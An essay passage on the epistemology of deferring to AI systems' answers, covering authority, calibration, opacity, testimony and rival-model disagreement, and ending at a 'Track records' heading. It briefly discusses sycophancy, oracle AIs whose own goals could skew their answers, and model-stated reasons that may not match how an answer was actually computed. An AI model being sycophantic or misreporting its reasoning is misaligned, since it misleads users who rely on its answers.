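# When it is rational to defer to an AI's answers

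## Deference, authority and oracles

Epistemic deference means adopting a source's answer because the source gave it, rather than because one has worked it out oneself. People constantly defer to doctors on diagnoses and to lawyers on what a statute means, usually without knowing the detailed reasons behind the answers. Philosophers have long asked when such deference is reasonable, mostly in work on testimony and authority. AI systems now match or beat specialists at some specialist tasks, so the same question arises about them. One complication is that often nobody can trace how an AI system reached a particular answer.

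A man sends an AI system a photograph of a mole on his forearm and asks whether the mole is cancerous. The system replies that it is a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. He has to decide what to do with this answer without medical training, and neither he nor his doctor could go through the billions of arithmetic operations that produced it.

Suppose a man asks an AI about a mole on his arm, and it answers that it is a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis. He can believe the answer, and he can act on it by cancelling his appointment with a dermatologist. He can also do one without the other. He may believe the mole is harmless but keep the appointment, because a missed cancer is so much worse than a wasted morning. Or, if no dermatologist will see him for months, he may act on an answer he only half believes. He can also use the answer as a hint. If he compares the mole with pictures of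 seborrhoeic keratoses, checks last summer's photographs to see whether it has grown, and decides from what he finds, he has not deferred to the AI, because his belief rests on the photographs and the answer only led him to them. Hints can be far less reliable than answers he would simply believe. A source that is right one time in ten can still supply useful leads if they are easy to check.

If a source is reliable, the fact that it gave a certain answer is evidence for that answer. The man with the mole lacks only the kind of evidence a dermatologist would use. Some early defenders of deference described it as believing without evidence. *Deference to Experts*, Worsnip's survey of the philosophical debate, traces this description to a needlessly narrow idea of evidence.

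### Authority and expertise

An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than a given person to find the truth in some domain. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) uses a fuller definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger. On this definition, A is an authority for a person S, in a given domain and at a given time, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach some epistemic goal, such as true belief, and if A has this ability because A is in a much better position than S. The superiority must therefore be real and S must have noticed it, which rules out both a charlatan with a following and a brilliant source that nobody has heard of.

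Authority in this sense is a relation, and expertise is not. An expert, on the account that Lange adopts from Alvin Goldman, has to clear an absolute bar, by being better in the domain than most people in the community. A second-year medical student is no expert on skin but may well be an authority for the man with the mole. Two leading dermatologists are both experts, and neither need be an authority for the other. It follows that nobody can settle whether an AI system "is an authority" before saying for whom and about what. A system that reads moles a little worse than a specialist could be an authority for nearly everyone on earth and for no specialist. (Lange calls an AI system that fills the role an artificial epistemic authority; whether any machine can fill it, given that many philosophers doubt that machines have beliefs, is a dispute of its own.)

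The limits of a domain are easy to miss. Worsnip gives the example of an epidemiologist who knows how a virus spreads and then judges whether the risk of infection outweighs the harm of keeping children out of school. That judgment depends partly on values, and knowing about viruses doesn't make someone an authority on those. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this kind of judgment outside one's expertise "epistemic trespassing". A general-purpose chatbot answers both kinds of question in the same tone, so users have to work out for themselves where one domain ends and the other begins.

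### Credence, calibration and defeaters

Saying that someone "believes" an answer leaves out how confident they are. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, someone who thinks it is three times as likely to rain tomorrow as to stay dry has a credence of 0.75 in rain. The man with the mole might start with a credence of 0.9 that it is harmless and move to 0.98 after reading the reply.

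Calibration is the match between how confident someone says they are and how often they are right. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80 per cent of the days when she gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for her other percentages. Calibration is useful, but a well-calibrated forecaster may not know much. If she gives the long-run average chance of rain every day, she can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

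A user cannot take a source's stated confidence at face value unless the source is well calibrated. Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, discusses an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao complains that, in his experience, an AI usually answers a mathematical question with no good indication of how sure to be of the answer, or with total certainty every time, whereas a human colleague will say when they are guessing. Schliesser adds, correctly, that accurate confidence would not remove the problem of error. When a well-calibrated source gives answers at 90 per cent confidence, one in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell from the answers which ones are wrong.

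A defeater is a consideration that removes or weakens the justification for believing what a source says. If the man learns that the system's developers trained it only on pictures of much paler skin than his, that is a defeater for its verdict on his mole. Lange lists four grounds for withholding deference, and each works as a defeater:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. It has a record on moles, and the man asks it about a rash.
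- There is evidence of bias or recurring error, as with the training pictures.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees. A dermatologist looks at the same photograph and wants a biopsy.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. The mole bled last week, and nothing in the photograph shows it.

Of the items on that list, an untrained outsider can most often supply the last, even if the system is a far better judge of photographs.

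### Three kinds of oracle

People have called sources of unexplained answers "oracles" since antiquity. The word comes from the Latin for "to speak", and it can mean the god's mouthpiece, the shrine or the utterance. The most famous shrine was Delphi, where a priestess, the Pythia, answered questions on Apollo's behalf. Herodotus (1920), in A. D. Godley's translation, tells how Croesus, king of Lydia, tested several of the Greek world's oracles to find out which to believe. He told his envoys to ask each oracle, on the hundredth day after they left his capital, what he was doing. That day he boiled a tortoise and a lamb together in a bronze cauldron, which he had chosen because nobody could guess it. The oracle at Delphi answered correctly. Croesus then asked whether he should march against the Persians, and was told that if he did he would destroy a great empire. He marched and destroyed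 his own empire. When he complained, the oracle replied that he should have asked which empire was meant.

Croesus tested the oracles rather well. He asked several of them at once a question to which only he knew the answer. But he asked just one question, about a present fact, and took the result as a reason to trust advice about a war. The test also could not protect him from misreading a true answer.

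Alan Turing gave the word its technical meaning. In 1936 he had defined the computable as whatever an idealised machine can do by following a finite table of rules, and had proved that some perfectly definite questions lie beyond every such machine. One of them is whether an arbitrary machine, given its table of rules, will go on printing digits for ever. In his doctoral work, published in 1939, he imagined a machine that can pause at certain steps and call an "oracle", which supplies the answer to an uncomputable question as if by magic. About the oracle's nature he would add only that "it cannot be a machine". The device let mathematicians study relative computability, that is, what would become computable if the answers to some given hard problem came free. (Not everything would. Turing showed that his argument about the limits of ordinary machines applies just as well to machines with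 an oracle.)

Computer scientists now usually describe a Turing oracle as a black box that returns the right answer in a single step. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Alan Turing* objects to treating the oracle as a component that somebody might fit into a new class of machine. An oracle is infinitely more powerful than any computer, and Turing introduced it to explore what no mechanical process can do. It is right by definition, so nobody has to decide whether to trust it. Real machines have no such guarantee, and Turing did not expect one of them, remarking in a 1947 talk that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

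The third kind of oracle is a proposed type of AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced systems into "castes", which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue long-range objectives. Pocket calculators already count as oracles that are superhuman in one narrow domain. The oracle design was attractive because a system that only answers questions seemed able to do less harm than one that acts. In the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, Pablo writes that Bostrom was apparently the first to suggest it. That is doubtful, since the reading-group guide also quotes an old reply in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the oracle as an idea people keep reinventing.

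For questions of deference, it is useful to define an oracle more narrowly, as a system that only answers questions and reaches its answers in a way the user cannot follow. A calculator is not an oracle in this sense for anyone willing to do the sum by hand. Many current AI systems do much more than answer questions, but someone who takes an answer from one without an explanation is in the same position as an oracle's user.

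### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

In the same book, Bostrom argues that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so its beliefs would "probably, on most topics" be more likely than ours to be true. He calls this rule the principle of epistemic deference, and the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* classes it as a heuristic. Bostrom applied it to the question of which values people should give such a system. He thought our present grasp of what is good was probably so flawed that we would do better to let the superintelligence work out part of it.

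The argument for deference is that if a source is more likely than you to be right, you should accept its answer. This argument needs at least three assumptions to justify believing a particular answer.

The case for deferring to an AI system requires it to have better beliefs than ours on the question at hand. A system that is better on most topics can still be worse on a particular one, such as a bleeding mole. Its answer can also be more likely to be true than ours without being likely to be true. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit any of fifty rare diseases. On his own he picks the right one 2 per cent of the time, and an AI system picks it 30 per cent of the time. The system is fifteen times as likely to be right, but its answer is still probably false. The patient should prefer that answer to his own guess, but he should not believe it. If he has nothing else to go on, he should give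 it a credence of 0.3.

Deference also requires the machine to report what it believes. An oracle in Bostrom's sense might be a mere tool, but it might also be an agent with its own goals that can act only through its answers. If those goals differ from the user's, the answer that best serves them may not be the one most likely to be true. In his reply, Yudkowsky argues that a system powerful enough to find superhuman answers has to steer its own search for them, so limiting its output to text does not free it of goals. A separate technical literature covers how to build an oracle whose answers aim at the truth. Even then, the listener can misunderstand an honest report, as Croesus misunderstood the oracle at Delphi.

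Deference also requires us to be able to tell that the first two assumptions hold, which philosophical work on human expertise suggests is difficult. Worsnip distinguishes between people the public regards as experts and people with a reliable record of being right. Public status is easy to identify, but people who have it can be biased or misinformed, and some of them lie. Reliability does justify deference, but checking someone's record requires an independent way of knowing the truth about the same questions, and whoever has that has little need to defer. As a possible compromise, Worsnip suggests accepting public status unless there are strong positive reasons to think the person unreliable. That seems workable for professions with long histories and open disagreements, but it would be a weak basis for trusting a new AI system, whose status may come mostly from its developer's announcements.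 The difficulty also grows as AI systems surpass us, because we can check fewer of their hardest answers.

### Opacity

Someone who cannot check a source's record might hope to follow its reasoning instead. The obstacle is epistemic opacity, a term that comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Opacity is thus relative to a person, much as authority is. What counts as relevant also varies, since one reader of a proof may need a step spelled out that another finds too trivial to mention.

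Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how hard it is for humans to know and understand why a method produces its outcomes. For Schliesser, people could often survey the process with enough time and effort, and the practical question is whether the output is worth that time and effort. This view suits a user with a deadline, such as the man with the mole, who isn't helped if a research team could work out in a year why the system answered as it did.

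Human experts are also partly opaque. A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and struggle to explain how. Schliesser points out that human minds are often opaque to one another in Humphreys's sense, and that much of what goes on in our own brains is opaque to us too. Large scientific collaborations divide the work so that no member understands all of it. If opacity alone ruled out deference, we could not defer to most of medicine or to a good part of physics, where researchers relied for decades on simulations they could not follow step by step.

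Relying on an AI still differs from relying on human experts. Humphreys held that opacity in computing has very different sources from opacity in divided human labour. In a collaboration, somebody understands each part of the work, whereas there may be nobody who understands any part of a large computation. Lange argues that human experts share a framework with their colleagues, which lets others reconstruct some of their reasoning even when they leave it unstated. A second dermatologist, for example, can usually tell how the first reached a diagnosis. Language models can print reasons on request, which narrows the gap, but nothing guarantees that those reasons match the computation that produced the answer.

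Opacity also matters less when people can examine the output without knowing how the system produced it. Tao's remarks concerned proofs, which mathematicians can examine regardless of what found them. A one-line diagnosis, such as the name of a skin growth, contains no steps to examine, so unless the man gathers evidence of his own, his reasons for believing it have to come from what he knows about the system.

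## Whether an AI can be an authority at all

If a dermatologist friend had told the man that his mole was harmless, he would be taking her word for it, whereas if he had read the result off a dial, he would be trusting an instrument. Philosophers give different accounts of when each is reasonable, and neither account fits a chatbot very well. It replies in sentences, as the friend would, but most philosophers who write on the subject presume that those sentences don't express beliefs or intentions. Much of the dispute over what kind of source an AI is concerns definitions, but one part directly affects whether the man may believe the answer.

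### Gauges, speakers and a third category

A driver who sees her fuel gauge at the halfway mark is right to believe that the tank is half full, because the fuel in the tank moves the needle. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, calls this an instrument-based belief and contrasts it with a testimony-based belief, which someone forms on another person's say-so. Philosophers usually require that a testifier intends to inform, is answerable for the truth of what she says, and can be trusted in the way that one person trusts another. By that standard, an automated announcement at a railway station is not testimony, and the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls it fake testimony.

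Freiman proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for what people learn in ordinary language from a nonhuman source. Another philosopher, Green, sees no need for it. Green argues that machines can testify, because beliefs from machines can have the same content as beliefs from people, the hearer uses the same abilities to form them, and the experience is the same. Freiman objects that this would attribute intentions and responsibility to machines. But Green could remove intentions and responsibility from the definition of testimony, and Freiman's argument doesn't show that this would be a mistake.

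Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives a better reason for a new category by asking what justifies scientists in relying on each kind of source. They can rely on a mercury thermometer because a physical process ties its reading to the temperature. The process must exist and work the same way over time, but the user need not understand it (Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody had an adequate theory of refraction). A computer simulation has no such physical link to the thing it simulates. Scientists rely on it because they know which equations it solves and why the method is sound, and in principle they could do the calculations by hand. An expert is reliable because she has good reasons for her claims, and people presume that she is reporting them honestly.

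Duede argues that a deep learning model, such as one that classifies moles, has none of these supports. No physical process runs from the mole's cells to the verdict in the way that heat flows to the mercury in a thermometer. Engineers can write down the function that the model computes, but not the principles that would explain when it works and when it fails. The model also isn't an agent with reasons and good will. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but on grounds that philosophers have yet to describe.

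This is persuasive about the thermometer, but it is less clear that the user needs a new category of source rather than better evidence about whether past success will carry over to the next case, which is an old question. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that AI is a novel case because "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. If they are right, there is no useful answer to whether the mole reader is really an instrument or an expert.

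### What an authority needs

The same disagreement recurs over authority. On belief-based accounts, an authority must hold beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons for them. On functional accounts, it must be better placed than the other person to supply truths, by whatever means. These accounts diverge sharply if Goldman's absolute threshold for expertise is the model, because that threshold is defined in terms of beliefs. For Goldman, an expert has more true beliefs about a domain than most people, fewer false ones, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. A system without beliefs cannot meet the last requirement, even if every answer it gives is correct.

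The definition of authority that Lange borrows is harder to place. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, builds it up in stages, starting from the simple idea that an authority is anyone whom others believe to be far better placed than they are. On that idea two people could be authorities for each other, each mistakenly looking up to the other. Jäger therefore requires the belief to be true, and then adds that the authority must be of use. The parts of the finished definition each have a job:

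- Authority holds only within a domain, so an epidemiologist's doesn't extend to whether schools should close.
- It holds at a time. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. A developer can replace the model behind an app overnight, so the qualification matters for machines too.
- It is relative to a goal, since one source may be better for knowledge and another for understanding.
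- The gap has to be substantial. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time.
- The other person must truly believe that the source can help. A mole reader could thus be an authority for a family doctor, and the doctor for her patient, without the system being an authority for the patient, who may never have heard of it.
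- The source must be able and prepared to help. An app whose developer has made it refuse medical questions fails here, however well it could have answered them.
- The ability must come from the better position. A friend who calms the man down so that he can think straight has helped him towards the truth, but not as an authority on skin.

This wording doesn't require the authority to hold a belief about the question. Jäger describes "Socratic" authorities, who may lack the answer but help others by bringing in new reasons and showing how the old ones fit together. A defender of the belief-based view can still reply that "epistemic position" and "prepared" sound like descriptions of a mind. Jäger accepts that people speak of instruments and theories as having authority, but suggests that the authority of persons is more fundamental, because persons made these things. That explanation fits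 a thermometer, whose maker knows what it measures, but is a poor fit for a mole-reading AI if its engineers know no dermatology and it outperforms the dermatologists who labelled its training pictures. Any authority the AI has would then exceed that of everyone it could have inherited it from.

### Hauswald's artificial authorities

In 2025, the philosopher Rico Hauswald made the best-known case for counting machines as authorities. Mizrahi (2025) sets out the argument that Hauswald had to answer in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. According to this argument, an authority must know or understand much more about its domain than a novice does, and knowing and understanding require states such as belief. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, cannot be authorities on this view because they have no such states.

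Hauswald points out, however, that a user's relation to a chatbot resembles a novice's relation to an expert in many ways. The user must choose between systems that disagree, as patients must choose between doctors, and must decide how much of their own opinion to keep after getting an answer. One could resolve the conflict by denying that the systems are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the definition of authority. Hauswald changes the definition, observing that people already defer to things that hold no beliefs or give no testimony. On his account, deferring to an AI means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough that one should adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth.

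Lange goes further and uses AI systems' lack of beliefs as an objection to belief-based accounts of authority. Lange finds it compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and concludes that any account that excludes them must be wrong. This argument will not persuade anyone who lacks that intuition. People also talk of obeying a satnav, but a theory of political authority doesn't have to account for that.

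Bell (2026) makes the most telling criticism of Hauswald in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, and someone who counts forty rings should believe that the tree is forty years old. On Hauswald's definition the rings would be an epistemic authority, which reduces authority to mere reliability. A functionalist can repair the definition by adding Jäger's clause about help. The rings would fail it because they give the same fact to anyone who can read them, whereas a chatbot answers the user's own question. Pocket calculators would still count as authorities, at least for people who cannot do the sums, but that seems tolerable.

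### Three objections to machine authority

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine draw on the idea of intellectual virtue to argue, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), that AI systems are not experts. Expertise, they say, requires understanding a domain and exercising intellectual abilities, and AI systems predict accurately without doing either. Nobody is therefore obliged to rely on them merely because they are accurate. In their view, we should instead trust the combination of an AI system and a human who has made it part of her own way of working, because together they have the abilities the system lacks.

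The functionalist can accept nearly all of this, because authority doesn't require expertise, as the case of the medical student showed. Majszak and Sartori likewise hold that the comparison between AI and human experts was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. Even the objectors allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from the bioethics institute at the University of Zurich. Still, virtues matter in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. A curious, open-minded dermatologist is more likely to stop at an odd-looking mole and ask a question that nobody trained her to ask. If a machine has nothing that serves the same purpose, its user should expect errors in unusual cases, even when its overall accuracy matches the dermatologist's.

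Mizrahi first argues that language models are "bullshit machines". The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without concern for whether it is true. If models produce text in this way, and if such text is not a reliable sign of the truth, then they fail to meet even Hauswald's relaxed definition.

The weak premise is that indifference to the truth makes a source unreliable. A thermometer is indifferent to the truth and can still be reliable. Indifference is alarming in a human speaker because concern for the truth is most of what keeps a person's statements accurate, and a person who loses it will say whatever suits him. A machine's answers can be tied to the facts in other ways, for example if its developers trained it on problems with known solutions and penalised wrong answers. They can also be tied to something other than the facts. Bell mentions sycophancy,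 the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, and a system with that tendency may be accurate until the user reveals which answer they hope for. The charge of indifference is therefore best treated as a reason to find out what a particular system's training rewarded. A bad finding would defeat the justification for trusting that system's answers, but not the answers of other systems.

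Mizrahi's other argument is that an authority that deserves our respect must be able to take responsibility for what it tells us and answer for it when it is wrong, and that a language model can do neither. Fricker makes the same demand of anyone who tells people things, which is one reason philosophers have not counted machines as testifiers.

Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, replies with the example of a heart. Doctors can assess whether a heart pumped blood, whether it did so in the normal way, and whether it does so reliably under normal conditions, even though nobody blames a heart. These norms come from the heart's function and apply without the heart having to understand them. A diagnostic system also has a function, so its answers can meet or miss a standard even if the system cannot be blamed for them.

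This shows that it makes sense to call a machine's answer defective, but not that the machine is accountable, since nobody can ask a heart to justify itself or make amends. The functionalist therefore needs to say what a believer loses when the source can't be held accountable. The loss is easiest to see by comparing two equally reliable sources.

### Modelling the machine as a speaker

Bell thinks both sides have spent too much effort on definitions. Even if we accept Hauswald's account, on which humans and machines are both authorities, we still don't know how a layperson should choose between two chatbots that disagree, because human and machine authorities may differ in the ways that matter for that choice. Freiman's new category has the same weakness, since naming what people learn from chatbots doesn't help anyone decide when to believe it.

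Bell proposes that philosophers keep the old concepts and model AIs as testifiers. They would reason as if the system were a human speaker, then apply the conclusion to the machine only where the similarity between the two supports it. Bell takes three conditions for doing this, slightly altered, from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The speaker and the machine must share observable features, such as a track record. In the human case, those features must produce or ground the conclusion, for instance that one should defer. And no known difference between the speaker and the machine may break that connection.

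An argument by the philosopher Amber Ross serves as Bell's worked example. John Hardwig had proposed that a layperson may defer to an expert whose reasoning is opaque only if she hasn't done the reasoning herself, cannot do it, and cannot assess the evidence. Ross carries this over to opaque AI. Neither people nor transparent models may have done the task on the scale required, no transparent model may be practically capable of it, and we must be unable to explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time that the task allows. Bell shows that a more literal translation would go wrong. If the rule were only that no person or transparent system has done the task, it would excuse someone who could easily do it but hasn't bothered. On seeing this, one goes back to the human case, finds the feature that the model left out, and adds it. (Ross's conditions are necessary ones only. An oracle that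 was always wrong could meet all of them.)

Bell acknowledges that the method has limits. It suits questions about the role a source plays but not questions about how the source is built, such as which kinds of training a model needs before its outputs can justify belief. It also encourages people to think of machines as human, although when used properly it supports only conclusions based on the features they share. A more serious difficulty is that someone must decide which differences make the comparison fail. Bell judges that whether it is correct to defer to experts doesn't depend on their intentions or on relations of trust. Anyone who thinks a speaker's assurance is part of what justifies the hearer will disagree, and the method cannot settle that disagreement.

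The man with the mole can ask what he would want to know about an unfamiliar doctor and look for the same facts about the app, without first needing to settle what the app is.

### Getting knowledge from a source that has none

A machine that knows nothing might seem unable to give anyone knowledge, even if it is useful. Baggio examines the principle behind this thought, one of a family called counter-closure principles. Under this principle, testimony can't create knowledge, because a hearer can know something solely from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too.

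The principle already faces counterexamples involving human teachers. Jennifer Lackey's example is Stella, a creationist teacher who rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately from good sources. Her pupils surely learn about evolution from her, although she doesn't believe the theory and so doesn't know it. Baggio adds Federica Malfatti's example of Lilith, who privately denies that humans are warming the climate but teaches the scientific consensus because she thinks it is her duty. If pupils can gain knowledge from teachers who don't believe what they teach, a machine's lack of belief should not prevent people from gaining knowledge from it.

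One might object that Stella only passes on knowledge from whoever wrote her textbook. Baggio follows Lackey in replying that a disbeliever could have written the textbook too. This reply doesn't rule out a weaker principle, that somebody at the start of the chain must have known, even if the people in between did not. Baggio sets this principle aside, but it matters most for AI, because it explains how Stella's pupils can know what she teaches them and still casts doubt on whether people can gain knowledge from a machine whose answers are new. The best evidence against it in Baggio's paper is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold gave biologists structures that had long eluded them, so nobody earlier in the chain had known those structures. If biologists can know a structure by relying on the prediction, then some knowledge starts with a machine.

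Baggio's main AI case is less convincing. Tom has had unexplained muscle weakness, chronic pain and episodes of paralysis for more than five years, and his partner enters his records into an imaginary system, HealthBot-X, which suggests the rare stiff-person syndrome and an antibody test to confirm it. His doctors form their belief on the outputs alone, then confirm it and treat him successfully. Once the test is back, however, their belief no longer rests solely on the machine, so by then the principle doesn't apply. The machine's answer has become a hint that they followed up, even if, as Baggio points out, they might never have ordered the test without it. The case tells against the principle only in the days before the result, when the doctors had nothing but the output. Whether they knew the diagnosis then depends on how reliable the system was and what they had reason to believe about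 its reliability. It doesn't depend on whether the system had beliefs. (Baggio argues that understanding can arise in the same way, which is a harder case to make.)

### What a speaker adds

Suppose an app and a dermatologist have each judged thousands of moles like the man's, and 95 per cent of each one's "harmless" verdicts have been correct. If he knows both records and nothing else that separates the two, he should be 95 per cent confident after hearing that verdict from either. Calling the app a testifier or an instrument doesn't change that figure. Lange's grounds for withholding deference, such as a question outside the tested domain, also apply to both.

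The classification can matter when the man doesn't know the chatbot's record. Some philosophers of testimony hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless there is reason for doubt. On Ernest Sosa's account, which Freiman discusses, people may trust their senses without first proving them reliable, but they need a rational basis for trusting an instrument, usually its repeated success. So the man might be entitled to believe the chatbot's first answer if it is a testifier, but if it is an instrument, he needs to know something about it before believing it.

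The man should not trust the system by default. Default trust is plausible for human strangers because we know that people mostly see what is in front of them and report it sincerely, and that they suffer when caught lying. Fluent sentences used to be good evidence that such a person had produced them. They no longer are, because a machine can produce them whether or not anything ties its answers to the truth. Sosa would go further, since he thinks testimony itself rests on trusting the instrument of language. Either way, the man needs evidence about this system or systems like it, and the name of the category doesn't supply any.

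The dermatologist might also add accountability. Some philosophers hold that telling someone something means offering an assurance, roughly "take my word for it". On this view, the speaker relieves the hearer of having to check the claim, and the hearer may refer any challenge back to the speaker. If the man's sister asks how he knows that the mole is harmless, he can send her to the dermatologist. Jäger reports that such accounts are controversial and leaves open whether an assurance gives a statement more weight than it already has as evidence.

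Accountability matters partly because it is evidence of reliability. A doctor who could lose her licence has a motive to admit when she is unsure, to look again, and to telephone if she later notices a mistake. This evidence helps most where her record is thin, as with a kind of mole she has seen only twice. People have long used such facts about a speaker's situation in place of a record. In seventeenth-century England, according to the historian Steven Shapin, people took a gentleman's word in scientific matters partly because he was free of the economic pressures that might tempt a merchant to lie. For an AI, the corresponding facts are whether its developer publishes error rates, lets outsiders audit the system, and must pay for the harm that wrong answers cause. If a developer has much to lose from a missed melanoma, a patient has some reason to expect that it tested the system carefully,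 though the test results themselves would be better evidence.

The rest of accountability concerns what happens after an error. If the mole turns out to be a melanoma, a dermatologist owes the man an explanation, and he may have a claim against her. An app owes him nothing, though its developer may, depending on the law and the terms he accepted. That is a good reason to prefer the dermatologist when the two are equally accurate, but it gives him no further reason to think that her verdict is true.

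## Testing whether the machine is the better judge

The man with the mole tries a second app, which flags the same growth as suspicious. He needs a reason to believe one app over the other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) examined the human version of this problem, in which a layperson hears two experts contradict each other. Hauswald has since posed it for two rival AI systems and, according to Bell, calls it the "subject/2-AI" problem.

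The worry goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert had to be blind. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because someone who lacks the expert's reasons can still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other
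- how many other experts agree with each of them
- how other specialists rate them, for instance through degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Arguments, agreement and credentials are weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person. A track record can be much better evidence, because anyone with enough cases with known answers can test the system on thousands of them in an afternoon.

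### Arguments that always sound good

Most of what a dermatologist could say to support her diagnosis is esoteric, in Goldman's sense that a layperson can't tell whether it is true. Her argument therefore seldom gives a layperson a direct reason to accept the diagnosis, but it may give an indirect one. If she can answer all of her rival's objections and the rival can answer none of hers, she probably knows more. A layperson can notice who answers the objections without being able to judge the answers. Quick, smooth replies are only weak evidence of knowledge, since coaching can produce them too.

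These signs are useful only if people who are wrong find them hard to produce. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Tao explains that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, emphasising the wrong things, and that AI "has broken that signal". Suppose that 80 per cent of correct human proofs read well and only 20 per cent of faulty ones do. A reader who starts out undecided should be 80 per cent confident in a proof that reads well. If 99 per cent of an AI's correct proofs and 98 per cent of its faulty ones read well, good writing should barely change the reader's confidence.

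The man could ask each app to rebut the other, but a language model can nearly always produce another reply. He can have the apps swap sides, and if the same one wins whichever verdict it defends, its win is not evidence about the mole. Their arguments can still help if they mention something he can check, such as whether the growth has the waxy, stuck-on look of a seborrhoeic keratosis.

### Agreement between models

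He might instead consult three more apps and go with the majority. Whether this helps depends on how their errors are related, as Goldman shows with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Let H be the claim that the mole is harmless. When a source X endorses H, the odds on H change by the factor

P(X endorses H | H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H | H is false).

If a second source Y agrees, the odds change by the further factor

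P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false).

If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong. A thousand followers who repeat whatever a guru says therefore add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

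Most real cases fall between copying and independence. Suppose the man starts at even odds that his mole is harmless, and each app gives a "harmless" verdict on 90 per cent of harmless moles and 10 per cent of dangerous ones. One such verdict should raise his confidence to 90 per cent. A second, from an app with independent errors, would raise it to nearly 99 per cent. But if the second app repeats 95 per cent of the first app's correct "harmless" verdicts and 60 per cent of its false ones, his confidence should rise only to about 93 per cent.

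Language models share many errors. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on the output of one another's models, so a mistake common on the web can turn up in all of them.

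Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about sources that depend on each other isn't true in general, and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can add evidence in at least one way. The calculation treats X's reliability as known, but the man may be unsure of it. If ten dermatologists have each compared several apps and all chosen the same one, their choice is evidence of the app's reliability, even if they now just repeat its answers. Their later agreement about his mole adds no further evidence.

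A second opinion helps only if its source could have noticed the first one's mistake. A biopsy can do this because it uses a different method. A reviewer who checks the first source's reasoning for flaws may also do it. Before relying on one AI system to review another's answers, someone can plant errors in those answers and count how many the reviewing system catches.

### Credentials and sponsors

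Patients don't usually follow their doctor's reasoning either. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that they can reasonably trust it because licensing boards and similar institutions check that doctors are competent. On this view, people who demand transparent AI mostly want it to be trustworthy, and there may be other ways to show that it is. One can check whether a diagnostic tool is accurate, whether small changes in the input disrupt its results, and whether its training data were broad enough.

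Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a doctor. A medical exam can rely on a few hundred questions because a person who answers them well can almost always do the simpler things the exam leaves out. An AI system may pass the same exam and then fail at something no doctor would get wrong. The exam questions may also have been in its training data. And since developers keep replacing their models, a useful certificate for an AI system would have to specify the version as well as the use.

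Interests carry over more easily, but they are mostly the developer's. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports that nonprofit organisations sponsored reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies sponsored. A company's tests of its own app deserve similar caution. (Sycophancy is a separate problem, because it biases the answers themselves.)

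### Track records

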